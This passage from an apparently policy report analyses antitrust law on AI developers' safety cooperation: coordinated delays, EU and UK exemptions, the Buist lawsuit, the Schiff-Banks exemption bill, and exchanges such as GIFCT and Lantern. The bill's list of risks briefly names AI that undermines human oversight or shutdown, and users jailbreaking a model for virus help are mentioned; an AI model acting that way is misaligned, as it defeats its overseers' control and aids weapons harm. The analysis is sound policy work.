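The terms of a delay also affect the legal risk. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and greatest if they sign an agreement to stop together. A scheme in which each developer has a separate contract with a shared auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test still halts another company's product. Firm commitments, verification and penalties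 would make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

An official cannot remove the risk of antitrust liability by informally encouraging companies to cooperate. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support prices. The White House's request that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agree on standards among themselves therefore gives them little protection. A law requiring developers to stop at a certain threshold would protect them, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for such a law.

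### European Union and United Kingdom

European law gives companies a clearer way to argue that an agreement does more good than harm. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. But it exempts an agreement if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must not impose unnecessary restrictions or eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

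In 1999 the European Commission granted a competition-law exemption to washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit as well as customers' savings on electricity bills, and the manufacturers still competed on price and quality.

AI developers could make a similar case for holding back models that give serious help with biological weapons until those models have safeguards. They would have to show that they could not achieve the same protection by acting separately and that they would still compete on other models. A general halt to training would be much harder to defend because it could end competition over new models. The developers would also have to persuade sceptical officials. Europe's top competition enforcer has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to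 Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Companies that cooperate on technology that benefits the public can still break European competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers were allowed to work together on the technology, but their agreement to limit its use was illegal.

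The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition and exemption. Since 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, has taken a generous view of agreements to fight climate change, and counts their benefits to all UK consumers. It has not extended that approach to AI safety.

| Cooperation | Likely US treatment | Likely EU and UK treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
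| Exchanging hashes, abuse signals or jailbreaks | Rule of reason, with little harm to competition | Usually outside the prohibition | Low |
| Exchanging test results on unreleased models | Rule of reason; worse if they reveal launch plans | Serious if they reveal launch plans | Moderate |
| Adopting a common safety test | Rule of reason; worse if it shuts out rivals | Usually lawful if open to all and only a minimum | Low to moderate |
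| Agreeing not to serve a particular customer | Possibly illegal per se, as a boycott | Possibly a serious restriction | Moderate to high |
| Coordinated delay | Possibly illegal per se | Illegal unless it meets all four conditions | High |

A delay agreed between the leading developers would affect customers in all three jurisdictions, so it would have to comply with the strictest of their competition laws. For a delay defended on safety grounds, the strictest is probably US law.

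### Evidence that the law stops cooperation

The clearest public example concerns distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had done this to their models on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

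No single company can see all of such a campaign, because the people behind it can spread their accounts over several services. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. But in testimony reported by Just Security, Meserole said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust law.

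This is better evidence than a general complaint about lawyers, because the companies had a commercial reason to cooperate. All of them lose when a foreign rival copies their models cheaply, so their own rivalry does not easily explain their silence. Meserole's distinction also fits the law, since comparing signs of distillation is an exchange of threat information, while countering it might mean agreeing to refuse certain customers or limit access to new models. But the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, and they may also have been reluctant to show one another details of their customers. The law can explain why they didn't agree on a response, but it is a poor explanation for why they didn't share evidence about suspicious accounts.

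Employees of leading developers often say in private that in-house lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation, according to an article in Just Security. The article was written by people who helped to develop a proposed exemption, so they have an interest in presenting the law as an obstacle, but the lawyers' caution makes sense. Companies that lose a US antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, and each can be liable for the whole sum. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the bill would be $360 million. Lawyers also have a personal reason for caution, because they would share the blame if an exchange they approved led to a lawsuit but would get little credit if it prevented an attack.

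A company that wants official clearance for a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is far too long when a jailbreak is spreading, but companies can seek clearance for a standing arrangement before they need it. The Forum has existed since 2023, so a member that blames slow clearance should be able to say when it applied.

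In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Just Security argues that the withdrawal added to companies' uncertainty. It probably did, because the guidelines had explained how officials would analyse a joint project.

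However, the guidelines had offered the largest developers little firm protection. Officials said they would not normally challenge companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, or a research partnership that faced at least three comparable independent rivals. A scheme that included most of the leading developers would have been unlikely to meet either condition, and neither assurance covered agreements that are illegal per se. The withdrawal also did not stop all cooperation, as the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later.

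### Evidence that companies exaggerate the barrier

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a competition-law waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and compared the companies' work to cooperation between airlines, Claims Journal reported. Sam Altman had said the day before that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

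These positions are compatible if OpenAI meant standards and Amodei meant limits on the pace of development. The companies' actions are more informative than either statement. Three direct competitors, all able to afford good legal advice, talked about safety for weeks without a waiver. Competition law evidently does not prevent such talks, though the companies could still be breaking it.

Some practising lawyers also think competition law leaves more room for cooperation than companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow companies to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

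Officials suspect that AI companies have another motive for complaining about the law. Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports Ferguson's suspicion of such requests as his personal opinion. But that suspicion also gives companies a sound reason to be careful, because their lawyers will be slower to approve anything that resembles a joint slowdown after hearing the head of the FTC talk this way.

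The two-company game shows when legal fear makes a difference. In the assurance game, if the risk of a lawsuit lowers the payoff from sharing by 1, a company needs to be 75% confident that its rival will share, up from 50%, so removing that risk could restart cooperation. In the game without the bonus, the company withholds with or without the legal risk. It can blame a real risk for its decision, even though removing that risk would not lead it to share.

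### X's lawsuit over the advertisers' alliance

The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019 to help brands keep their ads away from harmful content. The alliance published common definitions of such content, including terrorism and child abuse. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming they had conspired through the alliance to withhold billions of dollars in advertising after Elon Musk bought the platform. The federation closed the alliance two days later, saying the allegations misrepresented its work and had drained its resources.

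In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom did not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The commission also investigated whether advertising and advocacy groups had coordinated boycotts. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from one of these groups, Media Matters, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on advertisements that appeared beside extremist posts on X.

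X and the federation settled in July 2026. They said the agreement "resets the relationship between the two organizations", according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026) reported a pledge not to restart the alliance.

A federal court dismissed X's case against the advertisers, and X is asking the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit to revive its claims against ten of them. X calls their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). In August the Justice Department took X's side, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it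 had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

The lawsuit helped end a joint safety body, although no court found that it had broken the law. For a small organisation, the cost of defending itself can matter more than its chance of winning. A new information exchange should therefore have insurance or a legal fund before it starts work.

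The case is much weaker evidence that sharing safety information is illegal. X accused its customers of jointly refusing to buy from it, which is very different from platforms sending one another hashes. A safety scheme is most open to a similar claim if its rules oblige members to cut somebody off, and Lantern's do not. AI developers could handle distillation in the same way, by sharing evidence about suspicious accounts and letting each company decide whether to close them.

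### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

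Their complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis as acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also cite the statement signed in July by employees of several AI companies.

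The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

The court had not ruled in the case by early December. To reach trial, the plaintiffs will need facts that suggest an agreement rather than a shared opinion. This may be their greatest difficulty, because a company can praise an essay without committing to delay anything. They will also have to show that the alleged agreement slowed development and that subscribers lost something as a result. They can now also cite Anthropic's delay in November, though an unconditional delay is weak evidence of an agreement.

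The lawsuit still shows that public statements can be enough to bring a company into court, and speaking openly is not a complete defence. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest that a competitor help end a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the competitor had accepted. A chief executive who wants to slow AI development is therefore safer announcing what the company will do by itself, or asking for a law, than saying what it will do if a named rival does the same.

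*Buist* could also discourage companies from seeking clearance. Stan reports that the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If the court accepts that argument, lawyers may advise executives not to raise the subject in public. The case concerns the speed of development, so it has little bearing on exchanges of jailbreaks or abuse signals.

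### Telling a real barrier from a pretext

When a company says that competition law prevents it from cooperating, an official can ask it to name the information, the recipient and the rule it fears breaking. Promising a rival to hold back a model until March would raise a real legal problem, but sharing safety information in general would not, because most of it has little to do with prices, output or launch dates.

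The official can then ask when the company took legal advice and what changes its lawyers suggested. The company can answer without handing over the advice itself. Lawyers trying to make an exchange possible usually propose limits, such as removing launch dates or sending the material through an independent body. If nobody consulted the company's lawyers until the official asked, the law can't have been the original reason for withholding the information.

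A regulator can also check whether the company has shared the information in ways that require no agreement with a rival, such as publishing a safety technique or reporting a dangerous test result to a government body. The company may have good reasons not to do so, including security, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not prevent it, because that section applies only to agreements.

The official can also compare the company's safety cooperation with its commercial dealings. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and sells it computing power, so both have had to work out how to deal with a competitor without passing on sensitive plans. If a company's lawyers can manage that for a profitable contract but not for a weekly list of jailbreaks, the official should ask why the list is harder to share.

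Finally, the official can ask the company to commit in writing to start sharing a specific kind of information within, say, 30 days of receiving legal clearance. A company held back mainly by the law has little reason to refuse. If it wants to reconsider whether to share at all after getting clearance, the law was probably not the main obstacle.

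## Writing a competition-law exemption or guidance for safety work

When competition law does discourage companies from sharing safety information, officials can reduce the legal risk in several ways. The choice depends mainly on who might sue. A US company that cooperates with a rival may face legal action from the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, and customers or competitors seeking triple damages. Most of the tools protect the company against only some of these parties.

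| Tool | Speed | Whom it protects against | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Weeks or months, if officials are willing | The agencies that issue it | Later officials can withdraw it |
| Clearance letter | Often months | The agency that sends it, for the plan described | The plan changes while the companies wait |
| Registration of joint research | Companies file within 90 days of signing an agreement | Private plaintiffs and states, but only by ruling out triple damages | It does not cover release dates |
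| Statutory safe harbour | Usually a year or more | Agencies, private plaintiffs and, if Congress includes them, states | Congress draws it too broadly or lets it expire |
| Government-convened talks | Days to arrange | Nobody, unless a statute gives the talks legal effect | Officials favour the companies in the room |

### Tools that exist already

A policy statement suits exchanges that are probably legal anyway, such as sharing jailbreaks and abuse signals, because it gives cautious lawyers something to cite. When the Justice Department and the FTC invited comments on replacing their withdrawn guidelines, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several other groups asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. The Trump administration had also promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation.

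A clearance letter covers only one plan, so it loses its value if the companies do something else. One competition expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted asked for "prompt (!)" replies. The agencies could promise to reply within, say, 30 days for any plan that involves no prices, output or launch dates. They could also publish the first letter as a model, which would save smaller companies with similar plans much of the legal cost.

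Companies that run a joint research project can register it under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A court must judge such a project under the rule of reason, and registration limits a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of triple damages. In the earlier example of 10 million subscribers who each lost $12, the companies' liability would fall from $360 million to $120 million. Supporters of a new exemption argue in Just Security that AI research moves too fast for the formal contracts this process requires. That is true when two engineers compare notes on a new jailbreak, but the Frontier Model Forum's members already have a signed agreement and could register a long project to develop shared tests for biological risks.

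Companies are not protected from antitrust law merely because an official is present at government-convened talks, but a statute can protect them. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows officials to bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence under federal and state antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to delay an AI model would qualify.

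### The cybersecurity precedent

The United States has already gone from a policy statement to a statute once, on sharing information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies, "especially competitors", hesitated to share such information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a joint statement to reassure them, explaining that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans.

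The statement described only how two federal agencies interpreted the law. A customer or a state could still sue, and a court could disagree with the agencies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, provides that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

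The Act's supporters writing in Just Security concede that it may not have changed much about what was legal. They think its benefit was certainty. This is plausible, because a lawyer could check a proposed exchange against the statute instead of predicting how a court would weigh its effects. They give no figures showing that companies shared more as a result.

Congress also limited this certainty to ten years, and the Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. A stopgap funding law revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026, and negotiators left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Act still protects exchanges made before a lapse, but not new ones. Lawyers therefore have to check the current expiry date before approving an exchange, which is the kind of delay Congress meant to remove.

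The 2015 Act covers only some AI risks. Hackers stealing a model's weights would count as a cyber threat, but a chatbot explaining how to grow a pathogen would not.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to fill this gap. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks, and when they agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks. The protection for such agreements goes well beyond anything in the 2015 Act.

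The bill covers six risks, each defined as the potential for AI to do one of the following:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or secret development, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or public health;
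- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee it or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve other ends. A company that receives information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable controls against other uses. A recipient without those controls would lose its own protection, but the sender would not.

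The exemption would be an affirmative defence, meaning that a company relying on it would have to prove that it qualified. Courts often can't rule on such a defence until both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so an innocent company might still face a long and expensive case. The advertisers' alliance that X sued closed within two days, so a defence that took two years to succeed would have come too late. Congress could reduce this problem by telling courts to decide whether the exemption applies before the rest of the case begins.

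Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for a reply. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if it showed that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

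The exemption would also cover state antitrust law, because the bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 Act, which includes state laws consistent with federal ones. Writing the definition out in full would be safer than relying on the 2015 Act, which keeps expiring.

### What happened in the defence bill

The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican who leads the House effort with Democrat George Whitesides, offered a version that appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. Schiff and Banks filed theirs in the Senate on 13 July. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), which also lists that day's amendments, records that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". In the Senate,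 this means members had neither adopted nor rejected it and could take it up later.

The exemption's later progress is less clear. Gold (2026) uses "sought" in the headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but opens by reporting that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Both could be true if party leaders had agreed to include the text before any formal vote, since such agreements can fail in later negotiations. The defence bill was still unsettled in mid-November, when Democrats were trying to remove a provision on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Companies should not rely on the exemption unless it appears in a signed law.

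The wording changed between versions, mostly in the companies' favour. Latta's version required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and either agency could have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves out the FTC and makes the Justice Department prove its case in court. Both amendments protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, which left some doubt about whether a binding agreement was protected, but the bill expressly protects the agreement too.

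### Four cases under the bill

Suppose a developer finds that several users have tricked its model into helping with a dangerous virus, and it sends a rival the prompts and account details. Biological weapons are on the bill's list, and investigating misuse is a permitted purpose. Neither company has to notify anyone. The sender should remove anything that reveals its sales or plans, and the recipient should keep the material away from its sales staff. Each should keep a short record of what it shared and why, in case it later has to prove its purpose. The exchange would probably have been legal without the bill, so the main benefit is that a lawyer could approve it in an afternoon. The bill deals only with antitrust law, so sharing the account details would still raise questions under privacy law.

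Suppose three developers have models that are unusually good at cyberattacks, and they agree to postpone all three releases by 60 days while they improve their safeguards. Without an exemption, this is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal. Under the bill, they could notify the Justice Department and begin the delay later the same day.

The companies would have difficulty showing that safety was their exclusive purpose. If one of the three models was behind schedule anyway, the delay would also give its developer time to catch up. The bill's test is what the companies intended, so a commercial benefit would not automatically disqualify them, but an email describing the delay as a chance to catch up could defeat their defence. They would be in a stronger position if they had agreed in advance which test score counted as dangerous and an outside evaluator had reported the result.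 They would also need to comply with European and British competition law, which Congress cannot waive.

The bill puts too few limits on such a delay. It sets no maximum length and does not require the safety benefit to justify the harm to customers. The notice would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was late. Congress could limit each delay to 60 days unless the companies file a new notice, and require them to publish a summary that leaves out dangerous details.

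The third case involves two social media platforms that swap the account names of adults who approach children. The bill would not protect them, because all six risks it lists concern what AI might do. Even a chatbot that produces sexual abuse images falls outside the list. The platforms can still share this information under ordinary antitrust law, as Lantern's members do, at low legal risk.

But a narrow exemption could make platforms' lawyers more nervous. A plaintiff might argue that Congress protected some exchanges because it considered others illegal, and the bill has no clause ruling out that reading. A sentence stating that cooperation outside the list remains subject to the ordinary rules would be enough. Adding child abuse to the six risks would take more work, because the definition would have to extend beyond AI. A policy statement naming hashes and abuse signals would be quicker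 and probably sufficient.

Finally, suppose two developers agree to charge at least $30 a month and claim that the extra revenue will pay for safety research. The part of the bill on information exchange expressly excludes price-fixing and exchanges of price or cost information, but that exclusion does not apply to the part on coordinated delay. Because the latter also covers agreements "otherwise limiting" the use of AI, a lawyer could try to argue that it covers the price agreement, since higher prices limit use.

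The argument should fail, because raising revenue is far more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. But it shows that the text differs from the sponsors' description of it. The summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing among the things that stay illegal, without any such qualification. Congress could fix this by applying the ban on price-fixing to the whole exemption. It should not extend the ban on boycotts in the same way, since almost any joint decision to withhold a model could look like a boycott.

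### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters argue that some useful precautions work only if several companies take them together. A developer can slow distillation by first releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners. But this achieves little if a rival releases a comparable model to everyone, because a foreign company that wants to copy American abilities needs access to only one. The same problem arises when developers give the government time to test a model. Just Security mentions an executive order that calls for a voluntary 30-day review before release. A developer that offered 90 days on its own would give its rivals a two-month advantage.

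These arguments are strong for coordinated precautions but weaker for information exchange, which existing law mostly permits. Supporters add that an exemption would help small developers, which cannot afford long legal reviews and do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. An exemption would make it easier to share information with them but would not oblige anyone to do so.

Godoy reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, objects to companies asking for an exemption along with regulations that would act as "barriers to entry". A delay alone does not create such a barrier. If three leading developers wait 60 days, a smaller rival outside the agreement gains 60 days on them. But an exemption combined with regulations could create one if the leading companies helped to write a test that every developer must pass, then shared the techniques for passing it only with one another. Congress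 could prevent this by limiting the exemption to companies that offer the same safety information, on the same terms, to any developer able to keep it secure.

Law360 reported that the Trump administration had called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out of a profitable business. That criticism fits a general licence to slow down better than it fits the exchange of threat information. But the Schiff-Banks bill is broader than it looks. Developers could use it for much of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, because it covers training as well as release and includes self-improving AI among its six risks.

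*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and favours structuring safety talks so that companies don't need one. For example, an official could meet each developer separately, collect its test results and publish a recommended safeguard, and each developer could then decide alone whether to adopt it. Competitors can form an illegal agreement through a go-between, but the legal risk would be small as long as the official did not carry promises from one company to another. This approach would work well for sharing findings but badly for a costly delay, since no developer could be sure that the others would follow the recommendation.

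Most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one would have accepted an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers illustrate the arguments but don't measure professional opinion.

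Guidance is easy to withdraw, but this is also its weakness, because a company planning a two-year exchange needs to know that the next official will take the same view. Agency leadership can change suddenly. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* describes how Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Justice Department's antitrust division without a formal announcement. One panellist who preferred guidance admitted having little confidence in today's agencies.

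Guidance would also not prevent private lawsuits such as *Buist*, in which subscribers are suing over an alleged slowdown. It is still the best tool for sharing jailbreaks, misuse evidence and abuse signals, because the agencies could publish a statement and a model clearance letter within months, and the remaining risk of a private lawsuit would be small. A coordinated delay needs a statute, because only a statute can protect the companies from lawsuits by their own customers.

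### Whether permission is enough

An exemption would remove one legal reason for withholding safety information, but not the commercial reasons. For example, it would not have persuaded the self-driving car companies to share their crash data. Even the bill's supporters in Just Security accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

Legal permission to cooperate is most likely to be enough where every company already wants to, and distillation is the best candidate. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of under 700 per account, which an ordinary heavy user could reach. Companies that compared suspicious accounts would have a better chance of spotting the pattern. If they still didn't compare them after an exemption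 passed, they could no longer credibly blame competition law.

Permission could also help companies that don't trust one another, because it would let them sign a binding contract. In the two-company game without the bonus, both withhold and get nothing. If they first sign a contract with a penalty of 3 for withholding, each does better by sharing, and both get 1. Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break competition law, so companies that want to coordinate a delay may need an exemption to make such a penalty enforceable.

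This works only if both companies gain from the contract. Suppose one developer is so far ahead that its rival's information is worth 1 to it instead of 3. It still loses 2 by sharing its own information, so signing would leave it worse off by 1. The company that could teach the others most may therefore have less reason to join than they do. The bill would not compel it to join, nor would it compel a company whose chief executive refuses to deal with a rival.

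Karpf says regulation can shape what the market rewards and punishes, but an exemption changes only what companies are allowed to do. Congress could still learn from passing one if it required the companies that used it to report the number and kind of exchanges they made to the Justice Department each year. If the number had barely risen after two or three years, competition law was probably not the main obstacle, and the case for compulsory reporting would be stronger.

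## Setting up an information exchange that rivals will use

A company that is legally allowed to share safety information still needs somewhere to send it and some confidence that the recipients will handle it properly. GIFCT, Lantern and the Frontier Model Forum have each set up an exchange for this. They deal with different harms, but their founders had to settle the same questions: who runs the exchange, who may join, what members share, what they must give in return, how anonymous the sender stays, what recipients may do with the material, and what the public can see.

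### Who runs the exchange

Rivals are unlikely to send sensitive material to an exchange that one of them controls. Industry bodies run all three exchanges, and none belongs to a single company. GIFCT became an independent nonprofit in 2020, but its founders, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, kept every seat on its board. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) concluded that this could not last and recommended that GIFCT consider, in two years' time, giving people from outside the industry a share in the board's decisions. GIFCT paid for the study, but the researchers worked for BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, and BSR controlled the contents.

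Two years later the founders still held all four board seats. In GIFCT's report for 2023, the chair of its advisory committee, Ghayda Hassan, called for a larger board. GIFCT changed its rules in 2024, which allowed members to elect Discord and Twitch for 2026. But Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold three of the five seats, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, and all five belong to technology companies.

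The founders can argue that they should keep control because the board provides GIFCT's operating budget. Their control becomes a problem when their interests differ from those of smaller members, for example over fees, admissions or how much each company must disclose. An official can ask how the board voted on these matters. If the founders have never lost a vote, the elected seats may have made little difference.

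A company can also gain influence by supplying the technology. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a data-sharing platform that Meta built and provides for free. GIFCT's database was on the same platform in 2021. The Tech Coalition, not Meta, decides who gets access to Lantern, but a rival might reasonably ask whether Meta's engineers could see the rival's uploads and searches. A new exchange should set written limits on the host's access and have an outsider check the access records.

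### Who may join

Strict membership rules protect sensitive material but can shut out the companies that most need help. To join GIFCT, a company must publicly ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, be open to new technical tools, regularly publish figures on what it removes, commit to human rights, and support civil society groups that oppose extremism.

Large platforms already do most of this, but a small one may never have published such figures. GIFCT helps applicants free of charge, and three platforms produced their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with its advisers. Seven companies joined that year: Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox, Snap, SoundCloud, TikTok and a new platform called 4D Hype. GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees the same year. The fees could make it less dependent on its founders, but they could deter small platforms unless they are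 based on company size.

Lantern is free and accepts companies that don't belong to the Tech Coalition. Its main requirement is enough trained staff to review signals and investigate cases, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. One participant failed the annual compliance check that year and could not continue. Relaxing the staffing requirement would be risky, because a company without investigators might ban everyone whose name it received. An exchange can instead offer small companies a limited service, such as a hash-checking tool like Blipfoto's.

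The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the most exclusive, with six members. In February 2026 the Forum announced a plan, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Until that sharing begins, developers outside the Forum have no regular channel for warnings about jailbreaks that may also work on their models.

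Membership totals don't show whether an exchange shuts out small companies, because the totals leave out those that gave up or never applied. An official should ask how many small companies enquired, how many completed an application, and which requirement stopped the rest.

### How a hash travels

Suppose a video platform finds footage that an attacker filmed during a killing. Its software turns the file into a hash. If the footage fits GIFCT's agreed categories, the platform adds the hash to the shared database with a label describing the type of content or the attack it came from. The platform does not share the video or any information about the user who posted it.

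Later, somebody uploads the same footage to a second platform. That platform's software makes a hash of the upload, compares it with the database and finds a match. A reviewer then checks the footage against the second platform's own rules. Whatever the first platform decided, the reviewer may remove the footage, or leave it up because it is part of a news report.

The type of hash determines which copies the software catches. An MD5 hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, so the software misses a trimmed copy. PhotoDNA and another method, PDQ, give similar hashes to images that look alike. A PDQ hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and software commonly treats two images as the same if their hashes differ in no more than 31 places. A higher limit would catch more edited copies but also flag more innocent images.

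A hash gives a rival almost nothing of commercial value. GIFCT says nobody can turn its hashes back into the original content. A hash also doesn't show how the first platform found the footage, how many people watched it or who they were. The only sensitive figure is the total number of hashes a company adds, which might suggest how much terrorist material the company carries.

### How a Lantern signal travels

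A Lantern signal can reveal much more, because it may identify a person. In one case, Twitch reported suspected abuse to NCMEC and shared related signals through Lantern. Meta used them to find a Facebook account whose owner appeared to be coercing several boys into producing abuse material. Meta's investigation suggested that he was head coach at a children's football academy in the United Kingdom and posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. Meta reported its findings too. According to the Tech Coalition, British police later confirmed that they had arrested a man, who remained under investigation and on bail.

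The same steps apply to other signals. The sender finds a breach of its own child-safety rules, reviews it by hand, acts on its own platform and reports any crime. It then uploads the signal, tagged with the type of abuse. A recipient searches its own service, investigates any match and decides for itself what to do. Ideally, it then tells Lantern what it found.

Members can also send a signal to selected companies. In one trial, a platform noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts to advertise usernames on a second platform, where they offered more abuse material. It sent those usernames to the second platform, which took action against 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition now similarly limits who receives a signal when the suspected abuser is a child.

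Sharing an account name reveals little about the sender's product, but the risk of naming the wrong person gives companies a reason to share hashes instead, even when the name would be more useful.

### How a model weakness travels

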